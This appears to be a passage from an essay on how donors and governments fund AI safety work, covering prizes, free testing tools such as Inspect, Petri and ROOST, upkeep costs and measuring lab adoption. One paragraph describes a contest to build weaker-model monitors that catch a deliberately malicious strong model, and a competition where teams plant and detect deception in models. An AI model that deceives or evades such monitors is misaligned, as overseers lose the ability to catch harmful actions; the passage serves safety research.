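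For this reason, Delaney is pessimistic about specifying alignment. One alternative is a grand prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, paid only if a diverse panel of researchers agrees that somebody has solved the problem. But most progress will probably come in small steps, which a single prize at the end would reward badly. Hardware is easier to specify. A donor could promise to buy a set number of devices that let a data centre run AI models but not train them, provided the devices met fixed standards of cost and quality.

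AI control falls somewhere in between. A sponsor could take a strong model that researchers have deliberately made malicious and reward whoever builds a monitor, using a weaker model, that catches a set share of the strong model's harmful actions within a fixed compute budget. But entrants might tailor their monitors to that model's quirks. Schmidt Sciences tries to prevent this in a competition on detecting deceptive models. One group of teams creates the deception, and the others must find it without knowing in advance what to look for.

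Letting judges decide the winner can also cause problems. *Pulling on AI Safety with Money* describes a contest by XPRIZE, a foundation that runs large prizes. The organisers added rules partway through, and many teams dropped out. Several of the remaining teams met the published criteria, but the judges rejected them on subjective grounds and awarded no grand prize. A commenter on the essay adds that problems with a reliable score may not need a prize, since AI agents can already work on them. The author replies that prizes suit problems that have a clear end point but no way to score partial progress, such as proving that a new kind of model has some desirable property.

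### Three free tools

Prizes are an uncommon way to pay for software. Governments and foundations more often employ engineers or fund a non-profit to write it.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, has been free to use since May 2024. An Inspect test consists mainly of a set of tasks, the steps a model takes to attempt them, and a rule for scoring the result. Testers can run the same test on a different model, which makes it easy to repeat on each new release. A public collection has more than 100 ready-made tests.

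British taxpayers paid for most of this, but there is no public figure for Inspect alone. If ten engineers work on it at £150,000 each, it costs £1.5 million a year, about 2.5 per cent of the institute's budget. METR stopped developing its own framework and switched to Inspect, and the US centre has used it too. The best evidence from inside a lab comes from Anthropic, which built Petri on Inspect and released it in October 2025. Petri uses one AI model to question another and look for bad behaviour, and Anthropic has used versions of it in its safety assessments of Claude. The free framework saved Anthropic some work, but the company then spent its own money on something more ambitious, so c may have been negative.

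Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) is a non-profit that helps websites find and remove harmful material, such as images of child abuse. It launched in February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years. Foundations provided some of the money, but Google, OpenAI and other technology companies are also backers, so only part of the funding is a subsidy. One of its tools, Osprey, flags suspicious activity according to rules that a website's staff write. The chat company Discord built Osprey for its own use before sharing it, and the social network Bluesky has adopted it.

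There is little evidence that labs use ROOST's tools on their own products. OpenAI has instead supplied tools for others to use. In October 2025 it released two open-weight models that sort content according to a policy the user writes. ROOST helped test the models and explain them to smaller organisations. The release may well protect the public, but it does not lower OpenAI's safety costs.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University in Boston, lets researchers examine the internal values of large open-weight models. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary laptop and sends it to shared machines, which run the model and return the requested values. Researchers can also change those values to see how the model's answer changes. The National Science Foundation paid $9 million for the project. Its users are mainly academics. No leading lab has reported relying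 on it, as might be expected, since labs have their own machines and better models. Any benefit to labs comes through the papers that academics publish.

Labs have made more visible use of Neuronpedia, a donor-supported website for exploring what the parts of a model respond to. Google DeepMind used it in 2024 to present its research on the Gemma models, and Anthropic used it in 2025 for a tool that traces how a model arrives at an answer. Both labs had done the research themselves and used the site to show the results.

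### Tools that labs give away

Labs also release safety tools without any subsidy. OpenAI published a testing framework, Evals, in March 2023, more than a year before Inspect. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a model that screens questions and answers for harmful content. Companies run prizes as well. AIC FEE CTU's *CTU's Team AlquistCoder Places Second in Amazon Nova AI Challenge Finals* reports that the runner-up among the defending teams in Amazon's 2025 contest on secure coding models won $100,000.

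A lab can gain enough from giving a tool away to justify the expense. Outsiders find the tool's faults, researchers who know it are easier to recruit, and the lab looks responsible. A donor who paid for a general testing framework in early 2023 might therefore have bought something OpenAI was about to release. This weakens the shared-cost argument for subsidy, that no single lab would build a tool all of them could use.

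But labs choose what to release, and they have less reason to share a tool that works only on secret models or gives them an advantage. They may also hesitate to depend on software that a competitor controls. A government institute doesn't compete with labs, which may be one reason Inspect spread so widely even though OpenAI's framework already existed.

### Who pays for upkeep

Free tools need continual repair because labs change how outsiders connect to their models, operating systems change, and users find bugs. If a tool costs $2 million to build and $400,000 a year to maintain, five years of upkeep cost as much as the original work. But a new tool makes a more appealing announcement for a donor than another year of repairs.

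Inspect's future is fairly secure because the institute needs it for its own tests, and the non-profit Meridian Labs now helps develop it. ROOST's initial funding lasts until about early 2029, after which the companies that use its tools would be obvious funders to approach. The National Deep Inference Fabric is less secure because it has to keep buying computing time as models grow, and its academic users can't pay much.

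The AI Cyber Challenge has partly solved the problem by handing work to an established body. Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* reports that the winning team is working with the Linux Foundation and its Open Source Security Foundation to turn systems like those built for the challenge into standard tools for everyday use. Technology companies fund much of the Open Source Security Foundation's budget through membership fees, so industry may take over costs that taxpayers first paid.

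Companies don't always volunteer to support the free software they rely on. By 2014 much of the internet relied on OpenSSL, a free encryption program whose developers received about $2,000 a year in donations. Then researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that exposed passwords on many websites. Within weeks, large technology companies pledged several million dollars for OpenSSL and similar projects. A neglected safety tool could fail in the same way, and one that runs inside a lab may have access to very sensitive systems.

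Once a tool is established, a donor could ask labs to cover part of its upkeep. If five labs use the tool in the example and split its $400,000 annual upkeep, each would pay $80,000, a trivial amount for any of them. A lab that refuses may be hoping the others will pay. If all five refuse, that is some evidence that they don't value the tool much.

### Counting adoption

Tool developers usually publish download counts, which are weak evidence of how much labs use a tool. Automated systems download the same software thousands of times, and a lab may download a tool once and then run it on every model it trains. A more useful record would come from the labs and list the outside tools each lab uses, when it started using them, which models it runs them on and what share of its training runs or releases they cover. It should also include what each tool replaced, since a lab that swaps its own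 test for a free one saves money without necessarily improving safety.

Labs' published safety assessments name many of the benchmarks they use, so researchers could compare labs' use of SafeBench's winners with their use of entries that narrowly missed a prize. If, for example, labs adopted three of the eight winners and three of the eight best runners-up, the prizes probably made little difference to adoption, though they might still have encouraged people to create the benchmarks. The organisers would have to share their scores, and the researchers would have to allow for the publicity that winners receive.

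Similar records could show which part of Redwood's account fits a given lab. If research made a safeguard cheaper before the public noticed the danger it addresses, an efficient lab would adopt it anyway, while a lab that responds to pressure would wait until journalists or regulators took an interest. To tell the two apart, researchers would need the date each lab first switched the safeguard on and an estimate of its running cost at the time, but most labs publish neither.
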